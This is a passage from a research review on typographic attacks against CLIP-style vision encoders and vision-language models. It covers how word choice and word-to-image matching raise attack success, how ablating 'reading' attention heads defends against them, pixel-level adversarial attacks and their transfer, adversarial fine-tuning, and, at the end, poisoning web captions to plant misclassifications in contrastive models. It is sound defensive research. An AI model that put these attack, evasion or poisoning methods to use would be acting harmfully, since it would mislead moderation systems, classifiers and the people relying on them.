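The success of a typographic attack depends heavily on the word used. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) printed each of the 579 single-word ImageNet category names on all 30,940 validation photographs that a Base-sized CLIP had classified correctly, producing about 18 million attacked pictures. Each picture had eight copies of the word, in the positions Goh and colleagues used in 2021. Some words made CLIP report the printed category in fewer than 5% of pictures, and others in more than 20%.

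Wang and colleagues found two other influences on success:

- **Confidence.** The more probable the right answer was before the attack, the less often the attack worked.
- **Similarity.** The more similar the picture's embedding already was to that of the attack word, the more often the attack worked. This held for strong and weak words alike.

Both follow from the inequality for the apple and the iPod, because the right caption's lead is small when CLIP is unsure of the object or when the picture already resembles what the written word names. A note reading "pear" should therefore work better on an apple than one reading "lorry". SCAM pairs objects with unrelated words, so an attacker who chose words carefully might succeed more often than its averages suggest.

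Someone who sends a moderation system many pictures with the same word on each is easy to catch, so the researchers studied attacks in which no word appears twice. Matching words to pictures by their similarity in CLIP raised the success rate by 21% over assigning them at random. The same matches also worked against InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, so an attacker may not need access to the system under attack.

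They counted any wrong answer as a success because CLIP fairly often chose neither the object nor the printed word. A test with only two captions cannot detect such errors. But a longer list of captions seems to have only a modest effect on photographs of notes. OpenAI's Base-sized CLIP with 32-pixel patches scored 51.4% on RTA-100 when Westerhoff and colleagues gave it two captions per picture, and 47.2% when Azuma and Matsui gave it the names of all the objects and tags. On PAINT it scored 52.7% and 50.0%, respectively. The two teams also phrased their captions differently, which may account for some of the difference.

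### Testing a model that has no text encoder

The test in SCAM needs captions, so all 99 encoders it covers came with a text encoder. This excludes DINOv2, DINOv3, masked autoencoders and ordinary classifiers, the models most worth comparing with CLIP.

There is little direct evidence on those models. Wang and Ma found that the meaning of an overlaid word did not affect DINOv2's predictions. Noever and Noever tested a supervised classifier on pictures of lettering but did not compare its error rate with CLIP's under attack. No one appears to have published a test of typographic attacks on DINOv3.

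Such a test is most needed for DINOv3. DINOv3-H's average similarity between printed names and photographs, 0.234, almost matches CLIP's. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that text in an image may still affect systems built on an encoder trained without captions. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the word could move DINOv3-H's embedding in the right direction but too slightly to change the answer.

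A fair test would replace the captions with a linear probe for objects and use the same kind of probe for every encoder, including CLIP. The 2021 attacks on CLIP's image encoder also used probes, so the method can detect the weakness. The photographs used to train the probe should contain no readable text. Otherwise the probe could learn that the letters "iPod" are evidence for an iPod, and the vulnerability would come from the probe's training.

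The researchers would then print wrong category names on new photographs and measure

*E* = P(answer is *w* | *w* printed) − P(answer is *w* | *w* scrambled),

where *w* is the wrong word, scrambled in the way that Gjølbye and colleagues scrambled theirs. If a probe on DINOv3-H answered "iPod" for 9% of apples with the note and for 1% with scrambled lettering, the effect would be 8 points. Without the subtraction, errors caused by covering part of the apple would count as reading.

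A second probe, trained to name the printed word, would help explain a negative result. *Dyslexify* describes this design for CLIP, with every attacked image labelled for both its object and its word. At the last layer, a probe identified the word with over 99% accuracy in all the models tested. If the word probe did equally well on DINOv2 while *E* stayed at zero, the encoder's features would contain the word, but it would not mislead the object classifier. If the word probe failed as well, the features would not capture the word.

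It would be easier to add a text encoder to DINOv3 with the dino.txt method and then run SCAM. But that would test something different, because the added layers could learn the link between words and objects even if the vision encoder lacked it.

### What the comparisons say about the objective

SCAM compares caption-trained models and provides good evidence that caption matching alone does not make an encoder vulnerable, because some of these models lose almost no accuracy when the attack word appears. Those with short training runs probably resist the attack because they had not yet learned to read. But the large CommonPool models recognise 98% of the objects and still lose only 6 to 9 points when their training data has not been filtered with CLIP.

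None of the tested models was trained with an image-only objective or fixed labels, so the results can't show how much of the remaining weakness either would remove. Combining results from separate papers isn't a reliable way to make that comparison. Westerhoff and colleagues reported 64.2% on RTA-100 for a Base-sized CLIP trained on LAION-2B, while Liu, Ye and colleagues reported 56.4% for a model of the same description. This gap of about 8 points comes from procedure alone and is larger than some of the differences that people attribute to the objective.

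The missing experiment is to run the probe test on encoders that differ only in their training objective. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP and a DINO on the same 10 million images, but their CLIP may have only just begun to recognize text, so a small difference between the two would be hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues' billion-parameter CLIP and Web-DINO models would be a better choice, because both can recognize text but only the CLIP clearly links words to objects. If the argument from word–object alignment is right, the same printed word should change the CLIP's answers much more often than Web-DINO's.

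## Finding and switching off the parts of CLIP that read

Attack tests show how often a written word in a picture changes an encoder's answer, but not how it does so. To find out, several groups have looked for the components of CLIP that carry information about the word, then switched them off to see whether the attack still works.

Switching off a head gives stronger evidence than observation alone. A linear probe can recover a word that never affects CLIP's answer, and an attention head may draw heavily on the patches that contain the note but pass on nothing about the word. If CLIP goes back to labelling the apple as an apple when researchers switch off a head, that head was part of the cause.

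These experiments need controls, because switching off randomly chosen parts of a model can also improve its accuracy on attacked images. Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of attention heads in each of five CLIP models. In one of the five, accuracy on attacked images rose by an average of 7.9 points.

Interventions also reveal only how the finished model works. They can show that certain heads carry information about written words to CLIP's output, but not whether captions, training images or something else caused the heads to do this.

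### Defences that came first

Researchers had built defences against typographic attacks before anyone located the heads. In the inequality for the apple and its note, *d* · (*p* − *a*) > *f* · (*a* − *p*), these defences change the image embeddings (*f* and *d*), the caption embeddings (*a* and *p*) or both.

Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its image and caption embeddings by a learned matrix *W*, which projects them into a smaller space. They trained one version of the matrix to keep the spelling information in the embeddings and another, called "forget to spell", to discard it. A penalty, ‖*I* − *WW*ᵀ‖, kept the matrix close to a plain projection, so that it mostly selects directions instead of distorting them.

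PAINT changes the image encoder's weights, and so changes *f* and *d*. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues trained CLIP further on images with computer-added words, then mixed the old and new weights. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the formula as

*θ* = *α* *θ*₀ + (1 − *α*) *θ*₁,

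where *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *θ*₁ for the retrained ones. The mixing preserves abilities that the extra training would otherwise erode. A Large CLIP model patched this way gained 41 points on photographs of real notes, although it had not trained on the objects in them.

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix inserts a learned token before each category name in the captions, which moves *a* and *p* but leaves the image encoder unchanged. Azuma and Matsui compared the three defences on ten standard datasets, with and without a wrong category name printed on each image.

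| Defence | Original images | Images with a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% |

The projection lowered accuracy by 12 points on ordinary images and raised it by only 3 on attacked ones, so the directions it removed evidently encoded much more than spelling. PAINT gave the most protection, and Defense-Prefix lost the least accuracy on ordinary images.

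In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues came closer to locating the problem by training a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on CLIP's last layer. They picked out the features that were more active on average when an image had a word printed on it, and added others that pointed in similar directions. Suppressing these 495 features, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on the Disentangling photographs from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix alone reached 83% on the photographs, and the two methods together reached 88%. The gains combine because Defense-Prefix changes the captions' embeddings, while suppressing features changes the image's embedding.

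A feature in the last layer is a late sign of the word, though. It doesn't reveal which earlier component put the word there.

### How Dyslexify finds the heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced how five CLIP vision transformers of different sizes process written words. They printed a wrong category name at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

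The researchers fitted two linear probes to the class token at each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network, while the word probe's stayed low until the second half and then rose sharply. Within a layer, attention tended to raise the accuracy of both probes, and the feed-forward network tended to lower it. The researchers therefore looked for the attention heads that pass information about the word to the class token.

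To find the right heads, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text at the bottom, within the two lowest rows of patches. They gave each head a typographic attention score,

*T* = Σₓ [ Σₜ *m*ₜ *A*ₜ(*x*) / Σₜ *A*ₜ(*x*) ],

where *A*ₜ(*x*) is the weight that the class token gives to patch *t* of image *x*, and *m*ₜ is 1 for patches in the text area and 0 for the rest. Each image therefore adds the share of the head's attention to patches that goes to the text. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would give two full rows a share of 1/7, or 14%. In the Base model, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of those were in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved rapidly only after the layers that contained them.

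The researchers then went down the ranking from the highest score, switching off one head at a time. They left a head off if this raised accuracy on the attacked images and skipped it otherwise. They stopped after ten skips in a row, or when the next head would have brought the total drop in accuracy on clean images to one percentage point.

"Switching off" has a narrow meaning here. In each layer, the class token's new value is

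*h* = *z* + Σᵢ *H*ᵢ,

where *z* is its value before the attention step and *H*ᵢ is the contribution of head *i*. The researchers set *H*ᵢ to zero for the chosen heads, but only for the class token. The patches still received those heads' output.

Setting a head's contribution to zero also removes anything else it carries, so the researchers ran another test in which they left the heads on and changed only the class token's attention weights. They fixed its weight on itself at *α* and rescaled its weights on the patches to add up to 1 − *α*. Raising *α* made the attack less effective, and lowering it made the wrong word more probable. This is good evidence that these heads move the word from the patches to the class token.

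The heads seem to make a similar adjustment by themselves. In the Base model, the head with the highest score gives more total weight to the patches when a picture contains writing. The unaltered ImageNet pictures with a high total weight contained incidental text such as watermarks.

### What switching them off achieves

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without added words. The last column is for a different task, in which CLIP is given a picture containing a word and picks that word from a short list.

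| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with a wrong word | Change on clean images | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | +0.6 | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| Large | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | −0.2 | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| Huge | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | −0.3 | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| g | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | −0.7 | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | −0.3 | 74.8% → 54.5% |

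The method gained up to 22.06 points while switching off at most 10.1% of the heads. The loss on clean ImageNet-100 images stayed below 1 point, partly because the selection rule enforced that limit on the training images. On datasets not used in the selection, the loss was usually just as small, but the Large model lost 1.7 points on types of aircraft and 1.2 on food.

The researchers used computer-printed words to choose the heads, but the gains carried over to handwriting. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on the three older sets of photographed notes, so the heads evidently respond to more than a few standard fonts.

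On the Large model, Hufe and colleagues' method did better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% versus 62.2%) but worse on Disentangling (60.6% versus 82.8%).

### Words on skin photographs

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a model for classifying skin lesions that is built on a Large CLIP. They wrote wrong diagnoses on the images, such as "benign" on a picture of a malignant lesion. On one melanoma dataset, this lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the chosen heads brought it back to 81.4%. Switching them off also raised accuracy on clean images from that dataset slightly, to 84.4%.

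The defence recovered less accuracy on harder tasks. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, wrong words lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the defence raised it only to 24.4%. The words were added to the images digitally, so the experiment shows a weakness in the model but doesn't measure how often it would matter in a clinic. The defence still makes sense for medical classifiers, because they have little need to read.

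Probes recovered written words more accurately from a related model for chest X-rays than from the skin model. X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R", and the researchers suggest that the X-ray model learned more about lettering from them. If they are right, this is another case where the training images affect how well a CLIP-style model reads.

### Finding the heads without labels

An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a patch but not what information the head takes from it. Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that this makes Dyslexify's ranking noisy, and that its search becomes less reliable in deeper models. Dyslexify also needs thousands of labelled images. They published one alternative in July 2026 and another in November.

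Both start from a direction *u* in a head's output, which stands for some feature. Let *v*ⱼ be the information that patch *j* offers to the head and *A*ⱼ the class token's attention weight on that patch. The strength of the feature in the head's output is

*F* = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ · *u*).

If the raw attention score of patch *j* (its value before the softmax) rises slightly, *F* changes at the rate

*A*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ · *u* − *F*).

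A patch therefore contributes strongly only if the head attends to it and it holds more of the feature than the weighted average. The researchers add text along one margin of an image, average the positive rates over the patches with text (*M*₁) and over the other patches (*M*₀), and compute *M*₁ / (*M*₁ + *M*₀). A score of 0.9 means that text patches support the feature nine times as strongly as the others. A head's overall score is the average of these scores over many directions and images.

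In July, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* used random directions. Each head works in a small space, so a random direction has a reasonable chance of lying close to a real feature. The procedure needs 1,280 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute per model on one GPU.

The November method learns the directions instead. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but has a separate encoder for each head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. This allows a second score, clarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the images that activate a feature most. Computing it requires no labels or added text. A feature for lettering has low clarity because it activates on product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little else in common, while the pictures that activate a feature for mallards look alike.

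Both methods search the last fifth of the layers for heads whose scores stand out within their layer. They then make the class token attend only to itself in those heads. The table shows the November results, averaged over five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The last column gives the results for the generated scenes with neon signs, billboards and similar lettering.

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated scenes |
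|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

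The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for the Huge model on Disentangling. That test set has fewer than 200 photographs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The Disentangling column is also an inexact comparison. The July paper reports the same scores for Defense-Prefix but a higher average without any defence (about 51%), so the older methods probably had a slightly easier version of the test.

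Training the dictionaries seems to have added little to the text score. Random directions gave averages of 71.7%, 78.7%, 74.7% and 77.0% on the same four kinds of attack. Liu, Ye and colleagues also found that a simpler calculation with no dictionary predicted each head's effect better than their trained text score. The separate encoders matter mainly for clarity. With one shared dictionary for all the heads in a layer, the correlation between a head's clarity score and its measured effect fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in the Base model and from 0.40 to 0.12 in the Huge one.

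The table's last row leaves each head on until it behaves unusually. Let *φ* be the size of a head's contribution to the class token. The researchers record its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on images without text, then switch the head off for a new image only if

(*φ* − *μ*) / *σ* > *θ*.

They tuned the threshold *θ* for each model on half of the generated scenes. In the largest model, clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.1% when the clarity-selected heads were always off, but only to 84.9% with the threshold.

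Switching off the clarity-selected heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 points on printed words. This beat the best of 20 random sets in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. Random sets also did far more harm on clean images, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

### Lettering, not meaning

The selected heads respond to how writing looks. When Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the text score ranked the heads in almost the same order in the Base model (a correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order in the Huge one (0.79). In the Base model, even a blank border produced a fairly good ranking, so some of its "reading" heads may respond to the edges of pictures in general.

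Switching off the heads probably leaves the connection between the word "iPod" and the device intact but stops input from reaching it, since word–object alignment appears only in CLIP's last layer.

In another of the November tests, every image in the scoring set had one of the same five words printed on it, and the clarity score became unreliable. CLIP gives pictures with a shared word similar embeddings, so features for lettering looked as coherent as features for objects. In the Huge model, the score's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.28 to zero. When the researchers used DINOv2 to measure the similarity of the same pictures, the correlation was still 0.28. DINOv2's embeddings are evidently much less affected by a shared word, although the reason could be its training data rather than its training objective.

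### Inside vision-language models

A vision-language model usually receives the patch vectors as well as the class token, so keeping a word out of the class token may do little to hide it from the model. Hufe and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method.

The July paper tested the idea on the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. These encoders often lack a class token, so the researchers set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch. On multiple-choice questions about attacked images, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen models and 1.5 to 1.7 in the Gemma models. In the InternVL models, it rose by at most 0.2 points.

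The November results were similar, and a control made them look weaker. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads helped just as much on the easy and medium questions. Switching off the selected heads helped more only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore do not claim that their selection beats random choice in these systems.

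Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the text in the language model instead. They took photographs that contained writing and used an image-editing method to paint over it. For each layer, they subtracted the activations for the painted-over picture from those for the original, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. With those directions written as unit vectors *c*ᵢ, the intervention replaces each activation *h* with

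*h*′ = *h* − Σᵢ (*h* · *c*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for up to 72.9% of the variance in the differences, and removing the leading directions at one layer lowered reading accuracy by about 70 points. When the researchers repeated the procedure but painted over random areas without text, reading accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so the original directions are specific to writing. Removing the original directions also lowered reading accuracy on two other datasets, although the most sensitive layer changed.

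The layers where text was easiest to remove depended on how the system feeds images to the language model. Qwen3-VL-4B adds visual information at several early layers, and text was easiest to remove at layers 16 to 20 of 36. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 supply all the visual information at the start, and the most sensitive layers were 3 to 9 in Phi-4 and 2 to 3 in InternVL3.5. The design of the whole system therefore affects where text can be intercepted, regardless of the objective used to train the encoder.

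How cleanly the text could be removed also varied.

| Model | Counting objects | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.4% → 95.7% | 81.5% → 79.5% | 75.0% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% → 93.1% | 82.0% → 79.0% | 72.0% → 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.2% → 93.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 66.0% → 53.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 78.9% → 69.2% | 69.2% → 25.0% | 64.0% → 42.0% |

Only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly unharmed. Steinberg and Gal suggest that its text pathway competes with other visual processing, so removing text makes counting easier. The evidence is unreliable because the paper's tables give conflicting values for several counting results. Removing three directions from layers 17 to 20 raises the counting score by 2.1 points in one table and lowers it by 3.5 in another.

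The study also measured reading rather than attacks. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to read text in an image from the text's influence on its reasoning. Steinberg and Gal propose their method as a way to study attacks but have not yet shown that it stops any.

### Lost reading and attackers who adapt

Dyslexify describes its altered models as "dyslexic". Their word-recognition accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the word list. Hufe and colleagues say the models are unsuitable for any task that depends on reading. One such task would be filtering content in which a hateful slogan appears on a harmless photograph. Liu, Ye and colleagues have not measured how much their own method reduces a model's ability to read.

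A system that can do without text can use a simpler defence, which is to blur the text. The Dyslexify paper tested this by running a text detector on each image and blurring whatever it found. Blurring beat switching off heads in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. However, the detector must run on every image, while the heads need to be found only once. Blurring would also fail on any text that the detector misses.

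Attackers may change their methods once they know about a defence. Hufe and colleagues say they could not test this, because nobody can use gradients to optimise a typographic attack against their method. But an attacker can try different words, fonts and positions without gradients. Wang, Zhao and Larson made attacks more successful by matching words to pictures. Liu, Ye and colleagues expect their selected heads to catch changes of wording or font, since the heads respond to letter shapes in general, but they say heavily warped or very faint lettering could plausibly get past the defence.

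All the defences that change CLIP's weights or switch off its components require access to the model. Users of a closed vision-language model can only change what they send to it. *QuISE* finds the text in an image that influences the answer and replaces it with words unrelated to the image or the question. It does this twice with different replacements, and overrides the original answer only if both edited images produce the same new answer.

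### Whether the objective still matters

If a few attention heads process written words and switching them off does little harm, developers could train on captions as before and repair the model afterwards. The evidence supports this fairly well for a CLIP classifier that never needs to read. The repair takes little compute and works on models of several sizes, but it is incomplete. In the July tests, the Huge model still classified 14.4% of the RTA-100 photographs as the written word, down from 42.0%.

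The case for switching off the heads is much weaker for systems that need to read. The ideal repair would let a model report what a note says without letting the note change what it calls the object. Switching off the heads doesn't do this, because it keeps the lettering from reaching the class token at all. Encoder B, the imaginary encoder that stores the object and the word in separate halves of its embedding, could do both. A different objective or different training data might produce an encoder closer to it, but none of these interventions does.

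The experiments also don't establish where the heads came from. Liu, Ye and colleagues point to the caption-matching objective, but every CLIP model they tested had already been trained on captions from LAION-2B. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, prevented most of the errors by changing only the training images.

Researchers could help to separate these explanations by running the same head search on Cao and colleagues' models and, with a linear probe in place of captions, on DINOv3-H. If a small group of heads also carried words to DINOv3-H's class token, caption matching could not be the only way to produce such heads. If the model trained on text-free images had few of them, the training images would be at least partly responsible for the ones in ordinary CLIP.

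## Attacks that use no text

An encoder that ignores the note on the apple may fail in other ways. Attackers can alter an image's pixels or plant examples in the training data, and some pictures mislead a model without tampering. Changing the training objective makes a vision model safer overall only if it doesn't replace the typographic weakness with one of these others.

### Changes too small to see

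Researchers limit a pixel attack with a budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows one step up or down. In tests reported in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), attacks with this budget cut the average accuracy of undefended CLIP models across six datasets to between 2.9% and 5.9%.

Image-only models break too. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked encoders without using the classifiers built on them. For an image *x*, they searched for an altered copy *z* that minimises

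cos( *f*(*z*) − *μ*, *f*(*x*) − *μ* ),

where *f* is the encoder and *μ* is its average embedding. The typical change to a colour value was about 2.5 steps. A classifier on a small DINOv2 fell from 96.3% accuracy to 7.9% when they attacked the class token, and to 0.1% when they attacked the patch vectors. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 56.0% to 0.03%. These figures don't rank the two models, because CLIP had to choose among 1,000 categories and the DINOv2 classifier among only 20.

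A model's resistance to ordinary image damage does not predict its resistance to attack. The same DINOv2 classifier scored 94.5% on blurred images and 95.8% on heavily compressed ones. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 achieves the best results on ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted photographs that contains no attacks. No published study seems to have tested pixel attacks on DINOv3.

The best-controlled comparison is between training with labels and training on images alone. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022), Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on the same small photographs in three ways, with five runs of each. The image alterations used in training were nearly identical across the three. The attack in the table had a budget of 1/255.

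| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Contrastive, using labels | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Contrastive, image-only | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The image-only model did worst on both datasets. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity that Wang and Isola described. Without labels, a contrastive loss pushes apart photographs of two different dogs just as it does photographs of a dog and a lorry. Each class then spreads out, and its members lie closer to the boundary with other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class when training used labels, and 1.19 times when it did not. Detecting and removing the same-class pairs that training had wrongly treated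 as non-matching closed up to 68% of the robustness gap, which supports the explanation.

CLIP's loss can also treat two pictures of the same kind of object as a mismatch, so the argument might extend to caption matching. The controlled experiment doesn't test that, and it provides little evidence about image-only methods that never push images apart, such as DINO. Among ready-made ImageNet models, whether a DINO transformer or a supervised one is more accurate under attack depends on the attack. Under one attack with a budget of 0.25/255, DINO kept 51.5% accuracy and the supervised model kept 47.0%. Under a different attack with a budget of 1/255, DINO kept 14.1% and the supervised model kept 27.5%. The smaller budget is finer than an ordinary image file can store.

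In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gupta and colleagues. They compared seven image-only ResNet-50 models with a supervised one, all trained on ImageNet. Averaged over several attacks, the supervised model lost 55% of its accuracy and the others lost between 46% and 57%. Even SimCLR, a contrastive method, lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than the supervised model, although its accuracy under attack was lower (32.1% against 34.5%). When the researchers used the encoders to outline or detect objects, every model lost between 73% and 85% of its score under attack.

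Differences among three versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, may explain why such comparisons disagree. All three use the InfoNCE loss, yet the first lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues mainly attribute the improvement to small extra networks that the later versions add during training, though the image alterations and batch sizes also changed. The gap between versions of MoCo is far larger than the gap between most of the image-only models and the supervised one.

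DINOv2 did better in *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026), which attacked detectors that use frozen encoders to identify AI-generated images. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the attack succeeded on every image for CLIP and for Swin, a supervised transformer, but on only 62% for DINOv2. The researchers suggest that DINOv2's objective and architecture make the attacker's calculation less effective, but they did not test this. Their attack took 14 steps, whereas Pulfer and colleagues used 50 on a different task and reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0% when they targeted it directly. DINOv2 may therefore be harder to attack in a few steps but not much safer against an attacker who takes more.

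### Whether an attack transfers

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can design the pixel changes on another model and hope that they also work on the target. If these attacks transferred easily between models trained with different objectives, switching from CLIP to DINOv2 would give little protection.

In Musso and colleagues' tests, attacks designed on CLIP or Swin fooled the detector built on the other about 56% of the time, but fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Attacks designed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%. Attacks often transfer between CLIP and Swin even though the two have different objectives, so the objective alone doesn't explain the pattern. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between encoders was rare and followed no clear rule. It was more likely between models of different sizes from the same family,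 but unreliable even there.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason. An earlier theory held that pixel attacks exploit faint patterns that people can't see but that do help predict labels. Li and colleagues found that patterns useful to supervised models were of little use to contrastive models, masked autoencoders or diffusion models, and they call these patterns shortcuts specific to one way of learning. If so, each encoder could have its own shortcuts, which would leave all of them vulnerable, but often to different changes.

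Attacks can transfer well between CLIP models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single pattern of pixel changes that works on many pictures and carries over to other CLIP models, datasets and tasks. Designing the pattern on a changing selection of encoders keeps it from depending on the quirks of any one.

Developers often build on public encoders, so an attacker may know the encoder without knowing the finished system. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that this knowledge allows attacks nearly as effective as those made with full access, however the developer adapted the model. Pulfer and colleagues, however, found that under attacks on the public DINOv2, accuracy was 10.4% for a version adapted with small add-on matrices and 92.4% for a version whose weights had all been retrained. The two studies used different models and attacks, so retraining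 all the weights may protect some systems and not others.

### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images, whatever the original objective was. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, uses captions made from ImageNet's category names and trains the encoder to choose the right one despite the attack. This distorts the embeddings of things outside those categories. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided labels and captions altogether. Their method, FARE, minimises

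*L* = max ‖*f*(*z*) − *f*₀(*x*)‖²,

where *f*₀ is the original encoder, *f* is the one in training, and the maximum is over all altered images *z* within the budget. At each step, an attack finds the change that moves the embedding furthest, and training pulls the result back to where the original encoder put the clean image. Because clean embeddings stay roughly in place, developers can insert the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

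The table gives results for LLaVA with four versions of its encoder. The averages combine two captioning scores and two question-answering scores. The last column, TextVQA, measures how well the model reads text in images.

| Encoder | Average, original images | Average, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 37.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
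| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 27.6 |

FARE reduces total failure under attack to partial failure, but it also lowers performance on ordinary images, especially when the task requires reading. Training at 4/255 lowered the TextVQA score by about a quarter, compared with 11% for captions of COCO photographs and 8% for general questions. Letters consist of fine detail, which an encoder may have to ignore to resist small changes. Schlarmann and colleagues did not measure whether the weaker reading also makes typographic attacks less effective.

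Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that keeping the embeddings in place limits how robust the encoder can become. They trained a LLaVA system around encoders that had been trained from the start on attacked images and captions from the web. Under strong attack, this system beat FARE-style replacements by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, a captioning score, and by 11.7% in question-answering accuracy. Training an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA on attacked images made it worse on both clean and attacked images, so the encoder apparently has to be robust first.

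Malik and colleagues conclude that scale and learning from captions during this robust training both matter. But their caption-trained encoders were also larger and had seen far more data than the ImageNet classifiers used for comparison, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also found that applying strong random transformations to the image before processing restored much of an ordinary model's accuracy. The attacker in that test knew the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations, and an attacker who expected them could design an attack that works despite them.

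The same repair can be applied to image-only encoders. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies FARE to DINO and DINOv2. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes LORE, a successor that strictly requires embeddings to stay close to the originals and also works on DINOv2. The repair may not be general-purpose, though. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) reports that FARE needed training images from the task at hand, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues had used ImageNet for every task.

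Caption-trained models can also be attacked through their text encoder, which image-only models normally lack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested small changes to typed text and found that a robust image encoder gave no protection against them. With larger changes, CLIP and its FARE version both fell to nearly zero accuracy on a news-classification task.

### Poisoned captions

When a model trains on web captions, an attacker can influence what it learns about a picture, because whoever posts the picture can also write its caption. People usually assign or check the labels in a supervised dataset, but nobody reviews hundreds of millions of web captions.

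Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, made CLIP-style models misclassify a chosen photograph by adding copies of it to the training data with different captions that all mentioned the same wrong object, such as a basketball. The captions varied because training could otherwise lower the loss by changing the embedding of a single caption instead of the picture's. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs among 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million.

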